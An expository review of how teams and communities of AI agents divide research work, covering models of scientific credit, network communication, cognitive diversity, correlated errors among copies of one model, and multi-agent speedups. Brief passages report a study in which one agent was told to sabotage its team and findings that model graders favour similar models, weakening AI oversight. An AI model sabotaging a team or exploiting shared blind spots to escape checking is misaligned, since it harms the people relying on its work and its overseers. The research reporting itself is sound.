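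Pappu and colleagues contrast their AI teams with human teams, which earlier studies found could match their best member once they knew who that was. They didn't test people and models side by side. They also used two small, cheap models for these exercises, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

In a harder test, teams of different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered a hundred questions from each of five benchmarks. Teams that were not told which member was the expert scored up to 41.1 percent below a hypothetical team that picks a member with the right answer whenever there is one. The paper's summary is more pessimistic than this data, because it presents the figure as how far teams fell short of their expert even when told who the expert was. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the hypothetical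 team would have scored 47.5 percent. The real team scored 28 percent, and GPT-5, its best member, scored 29 percent alone.

The same team scored 36 percent when told which member was the expert on each question, still well below 47.5 but better than GPT-5. Informed teams beat their best single member on four of the five benchmarks, though one of those wins was by only 1.5 points, and came within a point of that member on the other. Teams without the information did slightly worse than their best member on four benchmarks and much worse on the fifth, a set of math problems, where they scored 63 percent and their best member scored 73.5.

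Compromising also has an advantage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered. The researchers suspect that both the compromising and the resistance to sabotage come partly from training models to be agreeable, but they didn't compare their models with versions without that training. Agreeableness might also help explain the finding in the title of another paper, *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026).

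An engineer who knows which model is best at a certain kind of question can avoid the problem by sending such questions to that model, without any discussion or vote. In the moon exercise, the most effective instructions an automated search found told the agents to copy the expert exactly. Identifying the expert is much harder. Pappu and colleagues could name the best member for each question because they had the answer key, which a team working on a new problem doesn't have. The gap between GPT-5's 29 percent and the hypothetical team's 47.5 percent roughly indicates how much a perfect directory would help on very hard questions, though some of it must come from lucky guesses that no directory could predict.

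## Why scientific communities gain from members who think differently

A team can send a question to its expert only if somebody on the team already knows the answer. In research usually nobody does, so people have to decide how many of them should try each approach. If they all weigh the evidence in the same sensible way, they may all pick the same approach and all be stuck if it fails. *Cognitive diversity*, meaning differences in people's methods, assumptions or knowledge, is one protection against this, and rewards that encourage people to try different approaches are another.

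In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can analyze X-ray photographs, or guess at the structure and build models from something like a child's construction kit. Everyone agrees that an individual chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. They have not found the structure, because only model building would have worked.

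Magnus (2007) treats Kitcher's argument as an account of science as distributed cognition, and argues that such accounts make sense only if the system has a task. The chemists have a task, but it is harder to say what the task of science as a whole would be, so Kitcher's argument is strongest when a community wants one definite answer.

### Six scientists and two methods

Suppose there are six chemists, and $n$ people working on a method have these chances of success with X-rays and with models:

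$$p_1(n) = 0.7\,(1 - 0.5^n) \qquad p_2(n) = 0.4\,(1 - 0.5^n)$$

The first person on a method achieves half of what it can offer, and each newcomer adds half of what remains. The methods are independent, so the failure of one doesn't affect the other. (Kitcher assumed that they could not both succeed, which simplifies his algebra.)

If all six members use X-rays, the community succeeds with probability 0.69. If two of them build models instead, the X-ray group's chance of success falls only to 0.66, and the model builders have a chance of 0.30. Both groups fail with probability 0.34 × 0.70, or 0.24, so the community succeeds with probability 0.76.

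To see whether anyone would volunteer to build models, suppose that each successful method earns one unit of credit, split equally among the people using it. Each person's expected credit is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

| X-rays | Models | Chance that the community succeeds | Expected credit, each X-ray worker | Expected credit, each model builder |
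|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.115 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.136 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.164 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.204 | 0.117 |

If all six chemists start on X-rays, one can raise her expected credit from 0.115 to 0.200 by switching to model building. A second gains by joining her, going from 0.136 to 0.150. A third would drop from 0.164 to 0.117, so he stays with X-rays. Neither model builder gains by going back, which would lower her credit from 0.150 to 0.136, so the four–two split is stable. It is also the best split available, so chemists who care only about credit do better as a community than chemists who care only about using the best method.

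These six people all think alike. A manager could get the same result by telling two of them to build models, and Kitcher himself imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who directs research. So a community needs its members to try different things, but they can all think alike. But a 2013 review, *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, argues that many of the benefits come from differences among the researchers, which matter more when the methods require different skills or nobody can list the methods in advance.

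Self-interest can also fail to spread scientists across methods. Kitcher considers methods that need a critical mass of workers before they have much chance of success. Suppose there are 60 chemists, each method needs 20 people to reach its full potential, and the first few contribute very little. By Kitcher's formula, a chemist who left the X-ray group on their own would have about a 0.3 percent chance of credit, compared with 1.2 percent for staying. If a laboratory of ten moved together, each member would have a 2 percent chance. Kitcher concludes that some local autocracy, with lab directors who can take their students along, may make a community more flexible.

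### Credit for being first

Under the *priority rule*, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit, and others get little or nothing, even if they were only a week behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this apparently harsh rule helps to spread researchers efficiently where a second success adds little benefit. Finding the structure of a molecule a second time, for example, is nearly worthless, whereas a second vaccine may help people who can't take the first.

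The rule changes the example slightly. Suppose credit goes only to the method that succeeds first, and each method is equally likely to be first if both succeed. At four–two, a model builder's expected credit is now 0.101, and would rise to 0.122 if they joined the X-ray group. The chemists settle at five–one, where they succeed with probability 0.74, which is still much better than 0.69 but below the optimum. Making the model builders' prize 25 percent larger would restore the four–two split.

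*Mechanisms for misallocating scientific credit* (2022) proves that scientists who maximize their own credit will usually not choose the projects that are best for society, but that certain rules can lead them to the best choice by giving some projects and people more credit than they deserve. These theorems are about idealized credit-seekers, so they don't show how well the actual habits of prize committees perform. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens 2013) examines ways the priority rule might fall short of its potential.

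The assumption that a second success is worth little also looks doubtful where first results are often wrong. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the case for the priority rule depends on findings being replicable, and that the rule systematically discourages scientists from checking them. The four teams that separately made images of the M87 black hole were valuable because they duplicated one another's work.

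Kitcher's chemists must also know how likely each method is to succeed and how many people are using it. He admits that this is an idealization but replies that scientists have a rough sense of when too many people are using a method. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes the coordination among real scientists as neither planned nor explicit. The Palau's crew divided up its arithmetic in a similar way after the gyrocompass failed.

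### When more communication makes a group worse

How much scientists should tell each other is a separate problem from how to reward them. According to UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5*, a course guide, Hutchins wanted to refute the common belief that more communication always makes a social system work better. He used a computer simulation in which each individual was a small network of linked ideas. Compatible ideas strengthened each other and incompatible ones weakened each other until the network settled on an interpretation. For example, a sailor who sees lights at night might decide either that another ship is approaching or that it is moving away, and would then tend to discount whatever didn't fit, which is called *confirmation bias*.

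Networks that didn't communicate could reach different interpretations because they started with different leanings, received different evidence or had different links between their ideas. Hutchins then let the networks influence each other, and increased that influence from one run to the next. The stronger the influence, the faster groups of networks settled on one interpretation or another, and they then hardly responded to new evidence. A group like this has a worse confirmation bias than any of its members would have alone.

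Giving one network the authority to decide for everyone didn't solve the problem by itself. If that network received no input from the others, their exploration had no effect on the group's decision. Hutchins compares this to a ship collision in which somebody had interpreted the situation correctly but the person in command never found out. When the others sent input to the deciding network without influencing each other, it followed the overall weight of their input and could change its decision.

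The members of Hutchins's networks share opinions, but Zollman (2007) found that sharing data can also make a community less reliable. His model, which he took from two economists, resembles a group of doctors choosing between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then updates her belief by Bayes's rule using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. If the new drug is better but they all give up on it, nobody collects any more data about it and the mistake becomes permanent.

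Suppose a new drug works 50.1 percent of the time, the pessimistic hypothesis is that it works 49.9 percent of the time, and ten doctors each try it on 1,000 patients. Each should expect 501 successes, but through bad luck each gets 490. A doctor who began 60 percent confident in the higher rate would be only 40 percent confident after seeing all ten sets of results, and would stop using the drug. If she saw only her own results and those of two neighbors, she would still be 54 percent confident and would keep testing. A community of AI agents that shared every result immediately would be in the same position as the doctor who saw all ten sets.

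Zollman compared groups in which everyone shared results with everyone to sparser ones, such as a ring in which each person has two neighbors. The sparser groups were more likely to end up with the better option but took longer. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that the benefit often disappears. With ten doctors who each had 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and zero when it worked at least 52.5 percent of the time.

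Larger groups also gained little from sparse communication, even with success rates as close as 50 and 50.1 percent. A fully connected group of 100 got the right answer 99.12 percent of the time and took an average of 20 rounds. A ring of 100 was always right but took 1,977 rounds. Sparse communication helped noticeably only when learning was hard because there were few researchers, the batches of data were small, or the options were nearly as good as each other. The ring was slower but never detectably less accurate.

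Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that withholding data is an odd way to fix a shortage of good data. Researchers could share everything but demand more evidence before they abandon an option, or some of them could keep testing the option that looks worse. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning*, find that even moderate confirmation bias improves learning in a model of this kind, because the group learns more slowly and so doesn't settle too soon. This seems to conflict with Hutchins's result, but his networks could push each other into agreement without new evidence, whereas a stubborn person in Zollman's kind of model keeps producing data that others can use.

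A community still has to agree eventually. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that keep people trying different things can also stop them from adopting a successful theory quickly. For example, a doctor who never accepts that a new drug is better will keep giving patients the worse one.

### Mavericks and followers

Kitcher's chemists choose between two methods, but researchers usually have many and don't know how good most of them are. The University of Pennsylvania's description of Michael Weisberg's research, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains how he and Ryan Muldoon model this as an *epistemic landscape*. Each point on the landscape is an approach to a topic, and its height is how much scientists would learn from it. In the model, scientists start out knowing nothing about the landscape and learn about it by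 moving around.

In their 2009 paper *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon compared scientists who ignored each other with two types who responded to others' work. *Followers* prefer approaches that others have already tried with some success, while *mavericks* avoid anything that has been tried. Groups of followers did worse than scientists who ignored each other, and groups of mavericks did far better than both. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive by giving them better approaches to follow.

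The simulations support diversity less strongly than they seem to, because the best group consisted entirely of mavericks. The case for a mixture therefore needs a further reason, such as the higher cost or risk of maverick research. Johanna Thoma (2015), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, blamed this result on implausible modeling choices. In her version, scientists could see and move further across the map, and groups that mixed people who explored new areas with people who worked near existing results did better, provided that the scientists weren't too inflexible.

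In a 2015 paper, Jason Alexander and two colleagues identified errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions and showed that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. They also found that learning from others may not help much on a very rugged landscape, where an approach close to a good one is often bad. Whether hiring more mavericks is good advice therefore depends a good deal on the shape of the landscape, which researchers in a new field can't see.

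### Whether diversity beats ability

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim in a 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their simulation used a ring of 2,000 points with random values of up to 100. Each problem solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 3, 7 and 10 looked that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. In a group, another member took over from that point, and this continued until nobody could find a higher value. A group of ten randomly chosen solvers reached about 94.5 on average, while a group of the ten who did best individually reached about 92.6. The best solvers tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

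Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose there are four possible solutions, worth 100, 80, 60 and 40, and a group starts from one of them at random. The first solver always reaches 100 unless she starts at 80, where she gets stuck, so she averages 95. The second gets stuck only at 60 and averages 90. Ten copies of the first solver still average 95, because they all get stuck at 80, but a group with one of each solver always reaches 100. Copies of one AI model resemble the ten copies of the first solver to the extent that their errors are correlated.

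The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both results in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argued that the theorem is trivial given its assumptions. It assumes that at every solution short of the best, somebody can find an improvement. A large enough random group will include such a person for every sticking point, so it is bound to succeed, while the group of "best" solvers consists of copies of one solver who sometimes gets stuck. In the example, the conclusion follows directly from the two solvers getting stuck in different places. Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity, and that computer scientists already knew about those benefits.

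The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the simulation against this last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). He argued that choosing people at random helps because it tends to produce a diverse group. But *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), which Singer wrote with lead author Patrick Grim and others, found that the result depends on how random the landscape is. On Hong and Page's ring, you can't predict a point's value from its neighbors, so a solver who does well on one ring has learned nothing that would help on another. On smoother landscapes, expertise carries over from one problem to the next, and the best individuals can make the better group.

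Thompson seems right that the theorem gives no general reason to prefer a diverse group of scientists to an able one. But it does show that people picked one at a time by their individual scores may all fail on the same problems, and one has to measure whether they do.

### Evidence from real research

There are far fewer observations of working scientists than models of them, and the observations are more relevant to racing and premature agreement than to which mix of thinkers works best. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes a study of scientists who determine molecular structures, much like Kitcher's chemists. They finished the structures with the most scientific potential faster than the others, but those structures had the lowest quality scores. If the scores were low because important structures are harder to get right, we would expect those structures to have taken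 longer.

Kitcher assumed that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct, which leaves no room for rushed work. ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) quotes a researcher on the temptation to cut corners when only the first to finish succeeds. The publishers PLOS and eLife now offer "scoop protection," which lets scientists publish a finding within a set period after someone else has published the same one.

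The history of research on stomach ulcers resembles Zollman's model. Doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria might cause ulcers. In 1954, Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers dropped the idea for over twenty years. Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible species poorly. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently successfully, but he couldn't publish his results and the authorities fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually established the bacterial cause and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

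Kitcher gives the similar case of continental drift, which a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing in the 1920s and 1930s when physics seemed to rule it out. People remember these stories because the minority turned out to be right. A fair test would also count the minorities who were wrong, such as the chemist Joseph Priestley, who defended the old theory of combustion long after nearly everyone else had given it up. Kitcher thinks Priestley's resistance was not bad for chemistry, but it is hard to say what chemistry lost by it or what else he might have found.

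Experiments and large datasets avoid some of this hindsight. Rosenstock and colleagues cite two experiments with some evidence for an effect like Zollman's. In one, less connected groups seemed to do better at finding high payoffs when the search was harder. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans compared thousands of published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of automated experiments. Claims from communities with overlapping authors and similar methods held up less often than claims from more independent groups. The scientists were not randomly assigned to their communities, so other differences between the communities could explain part of the gap.

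## Whether copies of one AI model can supply different ways of thinking

A developer can run thousands of copies of a trained AI model at once. They could form a very large research community, except that they all get stuck in the same places. The copies share the same weights but don't always give the same answer, because a language model picks each word partly at random and each copy can have its own instructions and files. How much the copies can add to each other's work depends largely on their *error correlation*, the degree to which they make the same mistakes on the same questions.

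### Why a thousand copies may be worth two

Suppose 100 people guess the weight of an ox, and each is typically off by 40 pounds. If their errors are independent, the high and low guesses mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by only 4 pounds. If instead half the variance of each guess comes from something that misleads everyone in the same way, such as the ox's thick coat, averaging can't reduce that half. The average is then typically off by about 28 pounds.

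In general, let $n$ estimates each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of errors have the correlation $r$. The variance of their average adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$, then divides by $n^2$:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\,r}{n}$$

The average of $m$ independent estimates has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

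$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, ten copies are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand copies to 1000/500.5, or about two. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so at this correlation it cannot exceed two. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no answers. The formula leaves out constant bias. If every copy guesses 30 pounds too high on every ox, the average is also 30 pounds too high, whatever the correlation.

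It also doesn't apply when someone can check the answers, as a computer can check a formal proof, because then one correct answer is enough. If a copy finds a particular proof once in a hundred independent tries, the chance that a thousand tries all fail is less than 1 in 20,000. A majority vote among the same copies would be useless. But if the proof needs an idea that the model never has, every copy will fail.

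For checkable problems, the important number is how often all the models fail together, which can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs. Suppose three models answer four equally common kinds of question. In one case, all three miss the first kind, and a different model misses each of the other kinds. In a second case, all three get the first kind right, and a different pair misses each of the other kinds. In both cases, each model misses half the questions and no two models' errors are correlated. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

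Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 math problems. All of them missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent. The best single model solved 83.6 percent, so choosing a correct answer whenever any model produced one would add 11 percentage points. On 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model always got the answer right. Without the options, every model failed on the same ten questions, presumably because a large group was no longer likely to include a correct guess.

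### How often AI models make the same mistakes

In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested copies directly with the card game Hanabi. They gave each player one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints. Models then read the opening rounds of 250 games and judged which convention each player was following.

Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong about 11 percent of the players it had evidence about. Three independent judges with that error rate would all misjudge the same player 0.15 percent of the time, but three copies of Opus did so 9 percent of the time. Beaumaster and Schrater calculate that the three copies failed together as often as 1.11 independent judges would. This effective number differs from the one in the formula because it is based on how often all the judges fail together, while the formula's is based on the error of their average. Having Opus write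 13 times as much reasoning before it answered made no real difference.

The weaker GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 percent of the time, yet three copies of it were worth 1.64 independent judges. Opus made fewer scattered errors, and its copies shared most of the errors it still made. A developer who judges a team of copies by the accuracy of one could therefore overestimate how well they guard against each other's errors, and the overestimate would grow as the model improved.

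Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best model was more accurate than the majority. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

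*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

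Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A wrong option can seem plausible to every model, and if the answer key has a mistake, the most accurate models will all be marked wrong in the same way. Agreeing more often than random choice would predict is therefore weak evidence that models think alike. The answer key in the Hanabi experiment was reliable because the researchers had set the conventions, but most of the shared error still arose because some players were hard for every model to judge. Three copies of Opus nevertheless failed together 1.66 times as often as that difficulty would predict, while teams of different models showed no such excess.

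Shared mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another, since a model that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to mark it correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and Llama 51 percent on a multiple-choice version with known answers.

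### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Many research tasks, such as proposing a hypothesis, have no single right answer, so people also worry that models will keep suggesting the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. To score similarity, they used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then compared the lists. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

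Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79 percent of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and the answers seemed to fall into two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a poor comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief can easily score above 0.7 for similarity. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, though pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often.

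This criticism shows that the similarity scores exaggerate the problem, but the metaphors are still very similar. In the original researchers' data, 90 percent of the answers compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and that nobody had asked a comparable group of people the same question.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared 22 models with 102 people on three standard creativity tests. The tasks included listing unusual uses for an object such as a fork and naming ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. The models' answers were individually at least as original as people's, but they resembled each other much more than people's answers did. Telling the models to be more creative narrowed this gap only slightly.

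### How much variety prompts and models add

The easiest way to make copies differ is to take several random samples or reword the instructions. For Kohli's nine judges, more randomness and different wording left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Wording has more effect on open-ended requests. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the classifiable answers to about 35 percent when prompts asked the model, for example, to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that prompts could make individual ideas rarer while the ideas from all the models together remained similar.

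Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared two sources of variety. They gave agents different personas ("You are an expert mathematician"), built them on different base models, or did both. The agents then voted on questions from seven benchmarks:

| Agents | Number needed to match 16 identical agents | Highest accuracy with any number up to 16 |
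|---|---|---|
| Identical | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different base models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Both | 2 | 76.9% |

The second row is the closest to a community of copies. Personas somewhat reduced the number of agents needed but raised the highest accuracy by only half a point, while different base models raised it by six points. Yang and colleagues used small models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the gains may differ in size for the best current models. They also compared the mixed teams with the average of three single-model teams. Part of the mixed teams' advantage might therefore come from including the strongest of the three models, which a developer could have used alone.

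Chen's results support this concern. Across all 455 possible trios of 15 models, a majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. When Chen used models of similar accuracy instead, three different models beat three samples of the best one by about 2.7 points. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between samples and 0.42 between different models. By the formula, three samples are worth about 1.2 independent answers and three different models about 1.6. Even unlimited samples of the best model would be worth only 1.25.

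Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why less correlation may not mean fewer shared mistakes. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have the correlation $r$, both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models from one family each accept 20 percent of false claims, and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same 9.8 percent of false claims. A partner from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which reduces the shared mistakes to 8.2 percent if the partner is equally accurate, but only to 9.5 percent if it accepts 25 percent of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them when they read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activity.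 Pairing models from different families reduced shared mistakes only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the activity, and slightly increased them with another.

*Fine-tuning* copies, or training them further, on different material might change them more deeply than a persona can. Kohli leaves open whether specialist fine-tuning would help, but calculates that halving the correlation among the nine judges would raise their effective number from 2.2 to 3.5.

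Copies can also work from different evidence. If each analyzes a separate experiment, random errors in the data will be largely independent even though the copies reason identically. This wouldn't correct a false assumption they all share. A manager can also assign them different methods, as with Kitcher's chemists. This works only for approaches somebody has already thought of, so the shared weights matter most when the community needs a new one.

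### How people compare

People also read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions, so we can't assume that their errors are independent when we compare them with models. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence questions, about twice as many as the nine models. But the test favors people because it defines the right answer as the majority view of 100 of them, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

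The forecasting data in Beaumaster and Schrater's study don't have this problem because events settled the answers. If their errors were independent, three forecasters from the most accurate tenth would all be wrong on 0.15 percent of questions, the same figure expected for the three copies of Opus. They were all wrong on 2.95 percent, which is about 20 times the expected rate but only a third of the copies' rate in Hanabi. The tasks were very different, so this comparison is rough.

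Forecasters who had received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15 percent more often than members of different teams. A forecasting course gives people far less in common than a shared education does, but the result suggests that people can share a method and still think fairly independently, as long as they don't copy each other's conclusions.

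*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Three older models had an average error correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. However, Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were. Spiro also found that the models' biases across five topics closely resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT came out. With only five topics, this could be a coincidence, but models that learn from human writing might well inherit human mistakes.

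Copies of one model therefore probably share more errors than a group of people would, though the size of the difference is uncertain. This gives an AI research community a reason to include members with different histories. These could be people, or models trained on different data or by different methods, so the evidence doesn't establish a need for human members.

### Where copies have the advantage

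Shared errors are sometimes useful. Suppose a job fails if either of two workers misreads an instruction, and each reads it correctly 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the job fails 36 percent of the time. If they always misread the same instructions, it fails only 20 percent of the time. Beaumaster and Schrater contrast this with a job that fails only if both workers are wrong, which happens 4 percent of the time with independent errors and 20 percent with shared ones. Copies are therefore better suited to writing parts of a program that must interpret a specification the same way than to checking that interpretation.

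Copies can also pass on what they learn far more completely than people can. Further training stores what a model learns in its weights, which a developer can copy exactly to every other instance. What one copy learns while working is in its notes and files, which the others can read but may not use equally well. A developer can also correct a mistake in every copy at once, but any mistake introduced by the new training will spread just as completely. Keeping some copies on the old weights would preserve a little variety and let the developer compare them with the new ones.

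## How teams and communities of AI agents perform

Even copies of an agent that understand a job the same way have to divide it up, and parts of most jobs can't be divided. Suppose one agent needs ten hours to write a program, and nine of those hours are spent on pieces that don't depend on each other. Five agents can share these pieces and finish them in 1.8 hours, but the last hour of work can't be split. The team needs 2.8 hours in total, so it is about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. A thousand agents would still need slightly more than an hour, and no team could be more than ten times as fast as one agent.

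Computer engineers call this *Amdahl's law*. If workers can share a fraction $p$ of the work equally and the rest has to happen in sequence, then $s$ workers are faster than one by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}$$

If agents can share only half of a job, five of them are at most 1.7 times as fast as one, and an unlimited number are at most twice as fast. Real teams should do worse, because these limits don't include the time agents spend coordinating.

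### Small teams of programmers

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the law on teams of one to five agents that all ran the same model. Each team had to complete 20 small programming tasks that together made up something larger, such as a library of math functions. In one version, 18 of the tasks were independent. In another, 10 formed a chain in which each task depended on the one before, and in a third, 16 depended on each other.

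When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. Teams with mostly independent tasks gained the most, as the law predicts, though only those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the limit it sets. Teams with mostly dependent tasks were on average 1.13 times as fast as one agent but used 5.8 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

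When the agents had to choose their own tasks, the median speedup was 0.88. At that rate, a job that took one agent an hour would take the team 68 minutes, compared with 44 minutes for a team with assigned tasks. Agents edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's work, or replaced a file that a teammate had finished earlier. Some started writing a function before the function it relied on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The agents also sent more messages, including some to encourage each other, and in many rounds they talked without finishing anything.

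Teams with fixed assignments often had to wait for their slowest member, while agents that chose their own tasks could take over unfinished work. This cut the typical wait from 2.6 seconds to 1.4, but the time saved was far too small to make up for the confusion.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents who organized themselves. The researchers already knew which tasks depended on which, and they gave the other teams a division of labor based on this. In most real projects, somebody has to work that out. Programmers also have software that stops people from silently overwriting each other's files, so better tools would probably have prevented some of the failures. Still, the Palau's crew settled on a sensible way to share the arithmetic without a plan, while these agents mostly didn't find a sensible way to share their work.

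*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from a book by the engineer Frederick Brooks, who warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The paper reports that teams of agents building applications were most efficient with about eight members. However, it measures efficiency by the tokens each agent used, and the team's total kept rising as it grew, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall. The measure also doesn't show whether teams of eight were the fastest or the best.

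### Which jobs suit a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked at the quality of the work instead of its speed. They gave six kinds of job to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each working alone and in four kinds of team. In some teams the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers together. Others had a coordinator, talked to each other directly, or did both. The table gives each job's worst and best team results, as a change from the score of a single agent:

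| Job | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Research on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Making items in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

An analyst's question about a company is easy to divide among agents, because one can read the regulatory filings while another searches the news. A single agent scored 34.9 percent on these questions, and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1 percent. Making a stone wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes only three quick steps: look up the recipe, put six blocks on a grid, and craft the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

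Kim and colleagues gave each team about the same total budget as the single agent, so each member could take fewer steps. This is a fair way to measure what organization adds, but a company that paid for a full budget for every agent might see smaller losses. The results for software and typed commands are also rough, since each score came from only 20 tasks, making each task worth five points.

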